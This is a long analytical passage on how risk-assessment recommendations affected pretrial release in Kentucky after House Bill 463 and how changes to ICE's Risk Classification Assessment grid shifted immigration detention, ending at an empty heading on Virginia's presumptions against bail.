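A third provision could have caused the opposite error. When a judge set money bail for someone charged only with misdemeanours, the law capped it at the maximum fine for the most serious charge plus court costs. Even if the judge overrode the presumption, the defendant might go home sooner than before because he could now afford the bail. Some of the increase in releases may therefore have come from the cap rather than the presumption.

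### Why so few more people got out

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, calculated that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

The 37 points are the difference between 63% and 100%. Releasing 100% is a demanding standard, because the statute let judges refuse release to people they found to be dangerous or likely to flee. A judge who made such a finding in good faith departed from the recommendation but still obeyed the law. The sources also disagree about whom the figures describe. The brief gives 63% and 67% as the rates for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but Stevenson's article gives the same numbers for all defendants. If the article is right, the low and moderate groups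 started somewhat above 63%, and full compliance would have added slightly less than 37 points.

The 4-point rise is smaller than the gains of 9 and 7 points in the table, which may be partly because the rate for high-risk defendants fell by 4 points. If nine in ten defendants are low-risk or moderate-risk, as in Albright's data, the three changes average out to a gain of between 6 and 8 points. The rest of the gap comes from differences in what the figures measure and over what period. A defendant who used to leave jail on the fifth day and now leaves on the first raises the three-day rate, but doesn't change the share of people released at some point before trial. Release rates also fell later, so a longer "after" period includes more of that fall.

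This still leaves the larger gap, between the rise in non-financial release and the rise in actual release. Among every 100 low-risk defendants, 22 more got non-financial release but only 9 more were out within three days. On balance, the other 13 would have been out by then anyway. Among every 100 moderate-risk defendants, 16 more got non-financial release, and 9 of those would have been out anyway. Stevenson attributes this to judges partly using non-financial release in place of small cash bail, which many defendants had been able to pay.

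Judges could have produced this result without singling out cases where complying made no difference. Before the law, 35 of every 100 low-risk defendants got non-financial release and 65 did not. Kentucky Pretrial Services put the overall release rate for this group at 76%, so about 24 of those 65 stayed in jail and the other 41 presumably paid. If judges had dropped the money requirement for 22 of the 65 at random, they would have freed about 22 × 24 ÷ 65, or 8 people who would otherwise have stayed in jail. The same calculation for moderate-risk defendants also gives about 8. The actual gains were close to this, at 9 and 7. The calculation is rough because it combines two sources that may count releases differently.

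Where most defendants can pay bail, a presumption against money bail is therefore bound to change the type of release more than the number of people released. Kentucky may be an extreme case because it abolished commercial bail bonds in 1976, so a defendant who can't afford bail has no bondsman to post it for a fee. That probably makes high bail harder to meet than in other states, but it doesn't affect a defendant who has the cash for a small bail.

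Replacing small cash bail still has some value. A defendant who would have borrowed $200 from his sister no longer has to, and he may leave jail in the morning instead of waiting for her to finish work. But it saves little money for a legislature trying to cut jail spending.

### The agency's early figures

An early evaluation of the law would have been more favourable. In January 2013, Kentucky Pretrial Services reported that non-financial release had risen from 50% to 66% since the law passed. The overall release rate had risen from 76% to 85% for low-risk defendants and from 59% to 67% for moderate-risk defendants. The agency also counted 279 fewer people in jail awaiting trial.

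The agency's starting figure of 50% is far above Albright's 32%, probably because the agency counted non-financial releases as a share of all releases, while Albright counted them as a share of all cases. If 32 of every 100 defendants get non-financial release and about 65 get out in total, non-financial releases make up 32 ÷ 65, or 49%, of all releases. If that explanation is right, the two sources largely agree about what happened, but the agency's figure makes money bail look much rarer than it was because it omits everyone who stayed in jail for lack of money.

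The agency also cited the 2011 release rates by risk level (85% for low, 67% for moderate and 51% for high) as evidence that judges were following its officers' recommendations. But low-risk defendants were released more often than moderate-risk defendants before the law too. These figures suggest that judges agreed with the ranking, but they would look much the same if judges had never heard a recommendation. A better test is how often judges followed the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac find that the median judge gave non-financial release to only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the presumption in almost two-thirds of cases. Some judges almost never followed it, while others followed it more than 70% of the time, and counties varied similarly.

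The agency reported that released defendants continued to appear in court and avoid arrest at about the same rates as before. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased. These findings can both be true, since releasing more people at an unchanged failure rate produces more failures. The small rise in releases weakens the case for the law, because whether the extra failures were acceptable depends on how many more people were released.

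### How the gains eroded

Non-financial release rose by 13 percentage points when the law took effect. Stevenson found that more than half of that increase had disappeared by January 2016. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the actual release rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years.

Judges' decisions moved back towards the old pattern while the presumption stayed in force. The legislature had strengthened the duty to consider the score in 2012, and that duty was still in the statute when a bill from the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) proposed removing it. Stevenson interprets the change in decisions as judges returning to their previous habits.

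That is plausible, but the later years are harder to interpret than the first few months. The jump in June 2011 can be attributed to the law because so little else could have changed so suddenly, but a slow decline could have other causes. Kentucky adopted a different score in July 2013, and the mix of people whom police arrest can change a good deal over five years. Release might have fallen after 2012 even without the law. If so, the presumption could still have been keeping some people out of jail in 2016, even though the overall release rate was lower than in 2010. Albright's data end in June 2013, so her comparison group can't show whether this was true in later years.

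If judges did go back to old habits, there are several possible reasons, based on the channels described earlier. A recommendation may protect judges from blame most when the law is new and widely known. Kentucky's judges face elections, and a voter who is angry about a crime in 2015 may not remember what the legislature recommended in 2011. Overriding the presumption took very little effort from the start, and a judge who has said "flight risk" several hundred times no longer has to think about it. Judges also had fewer reminders of the rule as time passed. Kentucky Pretrial Services had been speaking at judges' training events and encouraging its local supervisors to discuss their figures with judges, but such campaigns are difficult to keep up.

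Later figures suggest that money bail remained normal even ten years after the legislature presumed non-financial release for most defendants. The Advocate-Messenger's *Study says Kentucky’s 50th Circuit Court has been discriminating against poor defendants* cites state court data showing that defendants got non-financial bonds about 39% of the time in 2017. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* (2022) gives a rate of 40%. Both rates are somewhat above the 32% of early 2011, but they cover different sets of cases and come from years when the state used the newer score, so they can't show how much of the 2011 law's effect survived.

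### What a designer should measure

Before choosing a cut-off, a designer can use last year's files to estimate the most that a presumption of release could achieve. Among defendants who would fall below the proposed cut-off, the rule could free only those who stayed in jail, and the only others it could release noticeably sooner are those who paid on the second or third day. If 60 of 100 such defendants faced money bail and 45 of them paid within hours, the rule could free at most 15 people, even if it changed the paperwork for 60. A designer who wants to reduce the jail population would then do better to concentrate on cases with larger bail, for instance by requiring a stronger reason for any amount that the defendant has not posted after a day.

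The main measure should be nights in jail per defendant arrested, reported alongside the type of release. Kentucky's experience shows why the measure should count everyone arrested, since a share of releases leaves out defendants who stayed in jail despite the rule. If the law also diverts minor cases away from jail, the evaluation should compare only offences that lead to arrest both before and after the law, as Albright does.

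An evaluation also needs to continue after enthusiasm for the reform fades. The agency's January 2013 report showed releases rising at every risk level for which it gave a trend, so a legislature that judged House Bill 463 on that report might reasonably have stopped checking. But Kentucky's case-management system has recorded each defendant's risk assessment and the judge's decision since 2006, so the agency could have calculated each judge's override rate every month and noticed when it began to climb. Judges who drifted back to money bail had no particular reason to stop, and the legislature could have given them one by deciding in advance how to respond to rising overrides, for example by requiring written reasons once they passed a set level.

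## Separating the effect of the recommendation from that of the score

House Bill 463 introduced the recommendation on the same day that it made the risk level a compulsory part of the bail call, so either change could have caused the rise in non-financial release. Albright set out to separate their effects. Analysts elsewhere could use her method, since many agencies that score people keep the records it requires. Her estimates have shrunk between drafts, and the figures below come from the April 2025 version unless stated otherwise.

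### Choosing the cases

The method requires a period in which the score's formula stayed the same while the recommendation changed. In Kentucky, that period runs from the checklist revision of 18 March 2011 to the switch to another score in July 2013. It includes 82 days before the law took effect and almost 25 months after. Albright excluded years of earlier data so that she wouldn't mistake the effect of the March revision for a change in the judges' behavior.

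An interview can cover several cases, and a judge can revisit bail several times in one case, so Albright kept only interviews about a single case and only the first bail decision by a district judge. Later decisions are harder to interpret because they depend partly on whether the defendant managed to pay the first time.

She then reviewed the bill's roughly 110 sections and interviewed practitioners to find other provisions that might have affected the result. The main problem they identified was the instruction to police to issue citations for many misdemeanours. She used the Louisville police department's written procedures to identify these charges and dropped them from both periods. Officers could still arrest people for some of these offences, but those arrests were probably unusual cases, so it was safer to exclude the charges entirely.

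The last step was to rebuild the scores, because the court data contained risk levels but not the points Albright needed to compare people on either side of a cut-off. The data did include the facts behind the twelve questions, so she calculated the points using the weights from a 2010 validation report.

This left about 131,000 cases. The data don't record what the officer and the judge discussed on each call, and much of the later work is meant to get around that gap.

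### Comparing risk levels

The first estimate is a difference-in-differences that uses high-risk defendants as the comparison group, because the law recommended nothing for them. Before the law, judges gave non-financial release to 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright finds that the law raised this rate by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. Her detailed results show 16 or 17 points, depending on which characteristics she controls for, and cover 142,466 cases instead of 131,000. She doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it makes little difference to the conclusion.

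The effect is between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Non-financial release rose by 14.8 points from a base of 60% for defendants who scored 0, and by 10.1 points from a base of 18% for those who scored 13. Relative to the base, the recommendation therefore had the largest effect for the defendants judges had been least willing to release.

This comparison would overstate the recommendation's effect if hearing "high" on every such call made judges stricter with high-risk defendants. The rate for high-risk defendants barely changed in Albright's data, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely, though two opposite changes could have cancelled each other out.

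A bigger weakness is that the data cover only 82 days before the law. The two groups moved together in the spring of 2011, as the method requires, but there are only a few monthly figures to compare. A gap that was opening slowly over a year or two wouldn't show up.

### The cut-off between moderate and high risk

The second estimate concerns defendants close to the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. Albright estimates that after the law, non-financial release was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it, where the rate was 16%.

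The change of label accounts for part of that jump, and a difference in the defendants' criminal records may account for more of it. About 60% of defendants just above the line have an old felony conviction, compared with about 40% of those just below it.

Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the same jump in the earlier period and found 6.5 points. Subtracting it leaves 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points for the recommendation, meaning that about 6 more of every 100 defendants near the cut-off got non-financial release because of it. On a base of 16%, that is an increase of almost 40%.

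The earlier jump is the weak part of this calculation because it rests on few cases. If cases arrived at a steady pace, about 13,000 of the 131,000 date from before the law. One in ten cases was high-risk, so roughly 1,300 of the earlier cases were high-risk, spread over eleven possible scores. Only 22 of them had a score of 18.

Before the law, 18% of defendants with a score of 13 got non-financial release. At a score of 14, the rate was 16% after the law, and Albright describes the rates for high-risk defendants as nearly identical in the two periods, so the gap between the two scores before the law was about 2 percentage points. Her fitted estimate of that gap is 6.5. She fits a line through several scores on each side of the cut-off and measures the distance between the lines, which makes better use of thin data but depends on the shape of the fit. If the earlier gap was 2 percentage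 points, the effect of the recommendation at the cut-off would be nearly 11 rather than 6.2, close to the 10.1 she finds for defendants with a score of 13 by the first method. The estimate of 6.2 may well be too low, but there are too few cases from before the law to say.

### Correcting for judges who hadn't heard the level

If some officers left out the risk level before June 2011, the label had less effect in the earlier period than in the later one. Subtracting the earlier jump would then not remove all of the label's later effect, and some of the 6.2 points would be due to the label.

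Albright deals with this by using the other cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate. The law introduced a recommendation of release on both sides of that cut-off, so any change in the jump there should reflect a change in how many judges were told the risk level.

| Cut-off | What differs across it | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
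| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Label | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Label, felony records and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

At the low–moderate cut-off, the rate of non-financial release jumped by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If every judge heard the level after the law and a share *s* heard it before, the earlier jump should be *s* times the later one, so *s* = 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or about 0.80. Albright concludes that judges used the level in about 80% of cases before the law.

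For the moderate–high cut-off, let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the difference in felony records. Then

jump after the law = R + L + F = 12.7

jump before the law = 0.80 × L + F = 6.5.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R + 0.20 × L = 6.2, so

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L.

We can't calculate L exactly from these data, but we can set limits on it. Albright assumes that neither a worse label nor a longer record makes judges more lenient, so L and F can't be negative. L is largest when F is zero. The second equation then gives L = 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1, and R is 6.2 − 1.6 = 4.6. If L is zero, R is 6.2. Dividing these two values of R by the base of 16% gives 29% and 39%, which Albright rounds to 30–40%.

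The algebra is right, but the range is easy to misread. It looks like a margin of error, and it isn't one. It covers only the uncertainty about how to divide the earlier jump between labels and felony records, and treats the four measured jumps and the 80% as exact. The 2.0-point change behind the 80% is small enough to be chance, so the true share could be 100%, or well below 80%. The smallest possible effect of the recommendation is 12.7 − 6.5 ÷ *s*, and it falls quickly as *s* falls:

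| Share of cases in which judges used the level before the law | Smallest effect of the recommendation, in points | As a share of the 16% base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6.2 | 39% |
| 90% | 5.5 | 34% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 29% |
| 70% | 3.4 | 21% |
| 60% | 1.9 | 12% |
| 51% | 0 | 0% |

The share would fall to 51% if the earlier jump at the low–moderate cut-off were about 5 points instead of 7.9. That would be a large error, but the estimate comes from the same 82 days. Even then, zero would be only the lower end of the range, reached if felony records made no difference to judges.

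The correction works even if some judges still ignored the level after June 2011. Some may have, because the public defenders acknowledged that the 2011 act didn't explicitly require courts to use the assessment. The correction needs only the ratio between the label's effect before and after the law, so it works if, say, 72% of judges considered the level before the law and 90% did afterward. It also works if judges had always heard the level but began to take it more seriously, provided they did so to the same degree at both cut-offs.

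A more serious assumption is that nothing except the label changes between 5 and 6 points. A pending case adds 7 points, so nobody with 5 or 6 points can have one, while people with 7 or 8 can. A line fitted through the scores above the cut-off might therefore pick up judges' reaction to pending cases. If such differences accounted for 5.8 of the 9.9 percentage points, the label would account for only 4.1. The change of 2.0 percentage points would then be almost half of the label's effect, and *s* would again be 51%. The rates are somewhat reassuring, because judges treated defendants with 6 points much like those with 13. If pending cases had strongly influenced judges, the rate should have dropped visibly at 7.

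Albright's estimates also fell between drafts. The March 2024 draft estimated jumps of 13.7 points after the law and 6.1 before it, which put the recommendation's effect at 7.6 points, or 6.2 after a correction. That correction attributed the whole pre-law jump to the label, so its result is comparable to the bottom of the 2025 range. The range therefore fell from 6.2 to 7.6 points in 2024 to between 4.6 and 6.2 in 2025. Both drafts describe about 131,000 cases and find an effect in the same direction. The figure of 50% for defendants near the cut-off, which appears in McKay's article of January 2025, is the older estimate.

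### Defendants whose risk was obvious

The difference-in-differences estimate has the same problem, but it can't be corrected in the same way, because that would require knowing the effect of hearing any risk level compared with hearing none, which can't be estimated from a cut-off. The error is probably small. If one judge in five was new to the levels, and hearing them raised non-financial release by as much as 20 points relative to high-risk defendants, that would account for only 4 of the 15 points.

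Albright relies instead on the misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, who make up 7% of the data. Judges learned nothing new from these defendants' risk level.

The rate of non-financial release for this group started at 66% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. The information in the score can hardly explain this increase. A third of these people had faced money bail to begin with, which is also striking.

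Some of the 15 points could come from the cap on money bail for misdemeanours, which House Bill 463 also introduced, because everyone in the group faced a misdemeanour charge and the comparison group was high-risk cases of every kind. A judge who had been setting bail at $2,000, and could now set only a few hundred, may have decided that money bail was no longer worth setting. Comparing these defendants with high-risk defendants who also faced only misdemeanours would help, if there were enough of those high-risk defendants in the spring of 2011.

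### The effect of the labels

The low–moderate cut-off, used only for the correction, also shows how much the risk label affected decisions. After the law took effect, judges heard "low" for a defendant with 5 points and "moderate" for one with 6. The presumption of release covered both, but their rates of non-financial release still differed by 9.9 percentage points. The recommendation's effect at its own cut-off was between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. So in Kentucky the risk label affected decisions more than the legislature's instruction did, at least for people near these two cut-offs.

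The statute told judges to consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring for moderate-risk defendants, so the instructions on either side differed slightly. This difference can't explain much of the gap, which was already 7.9 points before the law, when there were no recommendations.

This limits the claim that rules matter more than scores. A judge who knows only the level has good reason to treat "low" and "moderate" defendants differently, since "low" defendants get into less trouble on average, and judges did so without any instruction. But a defendant with 5 points is hardly safer than one with 6. The officials who set the cutoff between them decided which one would be labeled "low", much as the legislature decided who would get the recommendation.

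The two effects are also closer in proportional terms. Stevenson found that 31% of moderate-risk defendants got non-financial release after the law, so 9.9 points is an increase of about a third, similar to the recommendation's effect on its lower base. The recommendation reached nine in ten defendants and raised non-financial release at every score up to 13, whereas a label matters most to people whom a different cutoff would have put in another group.

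Albright's equations don't establish whether the label or the recommendation had the larger effect at the moderate–high cut-off, where both had some effect. The label's effect (L) and the recommendation's (R) are equal, at about 5.2 points each, only if felony records explain 2.4 points of the earlier jump. Since the share of defendants with a felony conviction differs by only 20 percentage points across the line, a conviction would have to lower a defendant's chance of non-financial release by about 12 points. That would be a big effect, because fewer than one in five of these defendants got such a release. If a conviction lowered the chance by less, the label had a larger effect than the recommendation at the moderate–high cut-off too.

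Before attaching a presumption to risk levels, a designer should check whether the levels already affect decisions. The agency can recalculate scores from old case files and compare release rates just above and just below each cutoff. If the rate already jumps by 8 or 10 percentage points at a cutoff, moving that cutoff will change decisions even if the presumption stays the same.

### Differences between judges

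The 2024 draft contains a result that the 2025 version leaves out. Albright found that the recommendation raised non-financial release by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to get non-financial release, although the same recommendation applied to everyone in these groups.

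Most of the racial gap in the effect came from differences between judges. When Albright let the estimated response to the law vary by judge, the gap shrank by three quarters, and what remained could have been chance. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges in that handful of counties followed the recommendation less. A judge's response was about 4 percentage points smaller for each additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of the judge's defendants.

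She suggests that judges may get less political cover from a recommendation in more racially mixed places, but she also lists more ordinary explanations, such as more experienced judges working in larger counties. Whatever the cause, a rule that judges can set aside with two words will take effect only where they are willing to follow it. A statewide average of 15 points can include counties where hardly anything changed, and if the populations of those counties differ from those elsewhere, a rule worded identically for everyone can widen a gap between groups. An agency repeating this study should calculate the effect for each judge before reporting an overall average.

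### Why judges responded

Albright's results fit her theory that a recommendation shields judges from blame. But she had no measure of blame, so the results could also be explained by respect for the statute or reluctance to give a reason. In the abstract on her employer's website, she says more loosely that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

Some of her other evidence concerns the reverse case, in which an official is more lenient than a risk assessment advises. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The case shows that officials can be blamed for ignoring a warning, but not that a judge who follows advice to release someone escapes blame when things go wrong.

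*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, has firmer evidence. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and they returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Fear of blame can explain this pattern, but information can't, because the judges had the same information before and after election day. The result is consistent with McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a visible mistake hurts decision-makers more if they went against a recommendation.

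Researchers could make the same comparison in Kentucky, where judges are also elected, but it is harder to predict how an election would change the effect of a recommendation to release. Judges might rely more on the recommendation before an election because it gives them some protection from blame. Or they might set more money bail whatever the legislature recommends, in which case the recommendation offers little protection when they most need it.

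### Using arithmetic mistakes

Kentucky's design depends on a legislature changing a recommendation while leaving the score alone, which doesn't happen often. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) studies recommendations without a reform, by using mistakes in how they were calculated. Sentencing guidelines turn facts about the offence and the offender into a recommended sentence, and the people who calculate it sometimes make errors.

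Mistakes are useful to researchers because it is hard to tell whether a correct recommendation influenced the judge. Suppose the guidelines recommend four years for a robbery and the judge imposes four years. She may have followed the guidelines, or she may share the legislature's view of robbery and would have chosen four years anyway. Now suppose an arithmetic error on the worksheet raises the recommendation to five years for the same robbery. If judges who get such worksheets impose longer sentences than judges who get correct ones in similar cases, the recommendation must have influenced them. Bushway and colleagues found that mistakenly high or low recommendations did affect sentences.

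The design has its own problems. Complicated cases probably produce more mistakes, and they may also differ from simple ones in other ways that affect the sentence. Some mistakes may be deliberate, made by someone who wanted a particular result. A faulty worksheet may also misinform the judge, who may take five years to be the normal sentence for such a crime, whereas Kentucky's judges already knew the risk level that determined the recommendation. The mistakes therefore separate the recommendation from the facts of the case, but they don't separate the effect of information from the effect of blame.

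Agencies that use risk scores could do something similar with their archives. Kentucky's data contain the risk level that officers recorded, and Albright's rebuilt scores show what it should have been. Where the two differ near 14 points, the defendant got the wrong label and the wrong recommendation, while near 6 points only the label was wrong. Comparing the two kinds of mistake would give another estimate of the recommendation's effect beyond that of the label, though the analyst would first have to check a sample of paper files to confirm that the officers had made the mistakes and she had not.

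### When the experiment changes the judge

An agency could run a randomised trial, giving judges a recommendation in half of their cases and comparing the two halves. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that such a trial can give the wrong answer, because how much a judge responds may depend on how often she sees the tool.

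In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw Public Safety Assessment scores for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. The standard analysis assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. But a judge who wants to treat defendants consistently may be reluctant to rely on scores she sees in only half her cases.

In their main model, the chance that a judge follows the tool when she disagrees with it is

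baseline + *a* × (share of her cases so far in which she saw the tool).

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, and that following the tool every time would change the rate of cash bail by 30 percentage points. A judge who sees the tool in half of her cases follows it with probability 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the trial finds an effect of 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. If the county then adopts the tool for every case, the probability rises to 0.6 and the effect to 18 points, so the trial understated the policy's effect by a third even though it was properly randomised.

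Giving the tool to some judges for all their cases and to other judges for none avoids this problem but requires many more judges. The Dane County researchers had tested for effects of one case on another and found nothing significant. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with scores at one half, so it couldn't have detected an effect that depends on that share.

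A half-and-half trial can also overstate the effect of the full policy if judges have limited capacity to act on warnings and pay less attention to each one as they become more frequent. In another of their models, judges lose trust in the tool as they see it make mistakes, although in bail cases they can't see the mistakes that keep people in jail.

Raji and Liu applied these models to the Dane County data by simulating additional judges who behave as the models assume. In some simulations, the estimated effect changed as much as tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. These results show how large the problem could be if judges behave this way, but not whether real judges do.

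The problem is largely absent in Kentucky, because the law applied to every judge in the state at once and to about 90% of cases. The Kentucky estimates therefore describe judges who heard the recommendation constantly. A smaller scheme might get a weaker response from similar judges, for example if the presumption covered only one type of charge and came up twice a week. An agency that pilots a presumption should therefore assign it to whole courts and vary the share of cases it covers from one court to another, to see whether the response grows or fades as the presumption covers more cases.

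## Rules that favour detention: immigration officers and Virginia courts

Kentucky's legislators used a recommendation to get more people out of jail, but officials can also use one to keep people in. In June 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants in the United States, changed its risk software so that it could no longer recommend release. ICE didn't need a legislature's vote to make the change. Virginia's courts worked under presumptions of detention from 1996 until the state repealed them in 2021.

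### The immigration tool

By the end of January 2013, ICE officers across the country were using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. The agency kept the scoring rules secret. Evans and Koulish (2020) published them in *Manipulating Risk* after years of freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit.

When ICE takes someone into custody, an officer runs the program and first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness. The program checks whether the law makes detention mandatory, as it does after certain convictions. It then adds up separate points for danger to the public and flight risk. The danger points come mostly from criminal records, while the flight-risk points originally depended on factors such as family ties, a stable address and earlier absconding. The program rates each total low, medium or high.

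A grid turns the two levels into one of four results: release, detention with a chance to post bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". The officer states whether he agrees and gives reasons if he doesn't. A supervisor then reads the result and the officer's comments and makes the final decision. When the result is "supervisor to determine", there is no recommendation to override, so the supervisor can decide either way without justifying it.

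ICE doesn't show the result of its risk assessment to the detainee or to the immigration judge, who reviews the detention only if the detainee asks. As a result, no one outside the agency reads an officer's reasons for an override.

There is also less reason to treat these points as predictions than there was with Kentucky's. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the weights and received none. Nine flight-risk points were enough for a "high" rating, and in February 2015 ICE began giving 14 to anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014. The date came from the Obama administration's list of enforcement priorities. For these people, the risk level was itself a policy choice, even before the grid attached a recommendation to it.

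### Fitting the tool to its users

In February 2013 supervisors were overriding the tool in about a quarter of cases, often to refuse bond where the tool had suggested it. ICE had told its offices that the tool didn't replace local policy, and some offices detained everyone with a drink-driving charge. In January 2014 the agency changed the scoring and told its offices to expect fewer overrides. It raised drug possession from low to moderate severity and lowered the highest score that counted as low danger from 4 to 3.

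ICE had responded to the overrides by changing the scheme instead of persuading its staff to follow it. Evans and Koulish found no sign that the agency had first checked whether the people it relabelled were committing crimes after release. After a change like this, the override rate may fall only because the tool now recommends what officers were already choosing, so a lower rate doesn't show that they have started to trust it.

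In February 2015 ICE went further and removed the option of bond. Before this, two of the nine combinations of risk levels led to detention without bond. Afterwards, five did:

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Detain | Detain |
| High flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Detain | Detain |

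*Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a court statement for people suing ICE, gives counts of decisions by the agency's New York City office, drawn from ICE's own records. Officials set bond in 559 of 3,920 cases in 2014, 45 of 1,926 in 2015, and 1 of 1,524 in 2016. Outright release also fell, from 26% of cases in 2014 to 6% in 2015. The loss of the bond recommendation can't fully explain these declines, because ICE rewrote its flight-risk scoring in the same month and new enforcement priorities changed whom its agents arrested.

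### The change of 5 June 2017

Only people rated low on both scales could still get a recommendation of release, and that option ended on 5 June 2017. According to Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said it had removed "release" to bring the agency's processes into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. The department did not cite new evidence about risk.

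In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) used a regression discontinuity in time to compare decisions just before and just after that date. The chance of release, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases. If officers had been judging each case independently, they should have overridden detention recommendations much more often once these covered people the tool had previously treated more leniently. They did so only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse their overrides.

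Other events around the same date could distort this estimate, but the timing makes this less of a concern. The executive order came in January 2017 and the department's instructions to officers in February, so their effects should mostly appear as a trend before June. Agents are also unlikely to have arrested very different people on 6 June than on 4 June.

ICE's software update changed the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. Because both changes took effect on the same day, Hausman says he can't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations.

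The cut in referrals could matter a good deal, because a supervisor could release a referred person without contradicting the tool, while releasing someone it recommended detaining meant overriding it. After the update, "detain" and "supervisor to determine" were the only possible results, so referrals must have made up less than 10% of cases. If they had fallen by two-thirds, they made up less than 30% before. As many as 20 in every 100 people may therefore have gone from a referral to a recommendation of detention.

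In the 2018 New York records, the tool no longer recommended release for people with low ratings on both scales. It referred 144 of these 163 people to a supervisor and recommended detention for the other 19. ICE released five of the 163. In most of these cases, the tool did not recommend detention, and nobody had to justify a release in writing. But detention was the default, and the update had removed the recommendation that, in Albright's terms, gave a supervisor cover if a released person disappeared. It's equally possible that supervisors knew what the new administration wanted and would have detained these people whatever the tool produced.

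### Whether New York needed the new software

Hausman's declaration attributes the change in New York's decisions to the change in the tool's recommendations. It compares a release rate of 16% for the whole period from January 2013 to 5 June 2017 with under 2% afterwards. That comparison overstates the effect of the 2017 update in New York, because the rate had already dropped to about 6% in 2015 and 2016.

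The figures for people with low ratings on both scales point the same way:

| Year | Tool recommended release | ICE released | Largest share of release recommendations that ICE can have followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 56 | 62 | 100% |
| 2014 | 234 | 179 | 76% |
| 2015 | 79 | 29 | 37% |
| 2016 | 82 | 47 | 57% |
| 2017 | 148, all by 5 June | 33 | 22% |

The last column gives upper limits, because some of the people released were not recommended for release, as must have happened in 2013. In early 2017, New York's officials rejected at least three-quarters of the tool's recommendations to release low-risk people.

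Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, tracked overrides in New York by month. Among people with a low danger rating, the share of cases in which officials overrode the tool rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. It dropped in June, when the tool no longer recommended release. They conclude that officials changed their decisions first and that ICE then rewrote the software to match. Agents had also begun arresting people regardless of priority, so the tool was probably recommending release for a larger share of this group. That may explain some of the rise, because officials had more recommendations to reject.

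If other offices behaved like New York's, the national drop from 10% to 5% is what the software added to a shift already under way. That is still a large effect for an edit to a grid, but the same edit might have had less effect in an agency whose officers disagreed with its leaders.

### Why officers overrode "release" but not "detain"

Before June 2017, ICE officers overrode well over half of recommendations to release and almost no recommendations to detain. Overriding so many release recommendations isn't unusual, since Kentucky's median judge also overrode most of them. But overriding so few detention recommendations is very unusual, and Hausman knows of no other setting where this happens. In one bail study he cites, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

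He suggests that the difference may arise because ICE officers answer to supervisors and judges don't. This explanation works better if officers do what they believe their superiors want and follow the tool when it agrees, because officers who simply obeyed the software would have followed "release" recommendations too. New York's officials behaved this way in the spring of 2017, when they shifted towards detention after the department's instructions, although the tool was still recommending release. *The Human Factor* (2021) also finds that ICE officers' disagreements with the tool vary with the political context.

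The supervisors' reversals also fit this account, since an officer who expects to be overruled has little reason to write out a case for release. It's less obvious why officers attempted slightly more releases after June 2017, when those attempts were less likely to succeed. Perhaps "detain" now covered some people so plainly low-risk that a few officers objected.

Fear of blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, is the main rival explanation, but it doesn't alone explain why officers differ from judges. Releasing someone whom the tool said to detain is the most visible mistake, yet judges face that risk too and still override "detain" often. Officers may also favour detention more than judges do. ICE could test how much supervision matters by letting a randomly chosen half of its officers release people without a supervisor's approval. If those officers started overriding "detain" more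 often, that would show fear of reversal had been holding them back.

None of this evidence covers 2025 or 2026, by which time detention policy had changed again, so it can't show how much officers now rely on the tool. The share of mandatory cases would be the first thing to check. The program looks for mandatory detention before it applies the grid, so the risk levels can affect fewer decisions when the agency places more people in that category. Koulish and Evans estimate that about a third of New York's detainees were in it between 2013 and 2019.

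### Virginia's presumptions against bail

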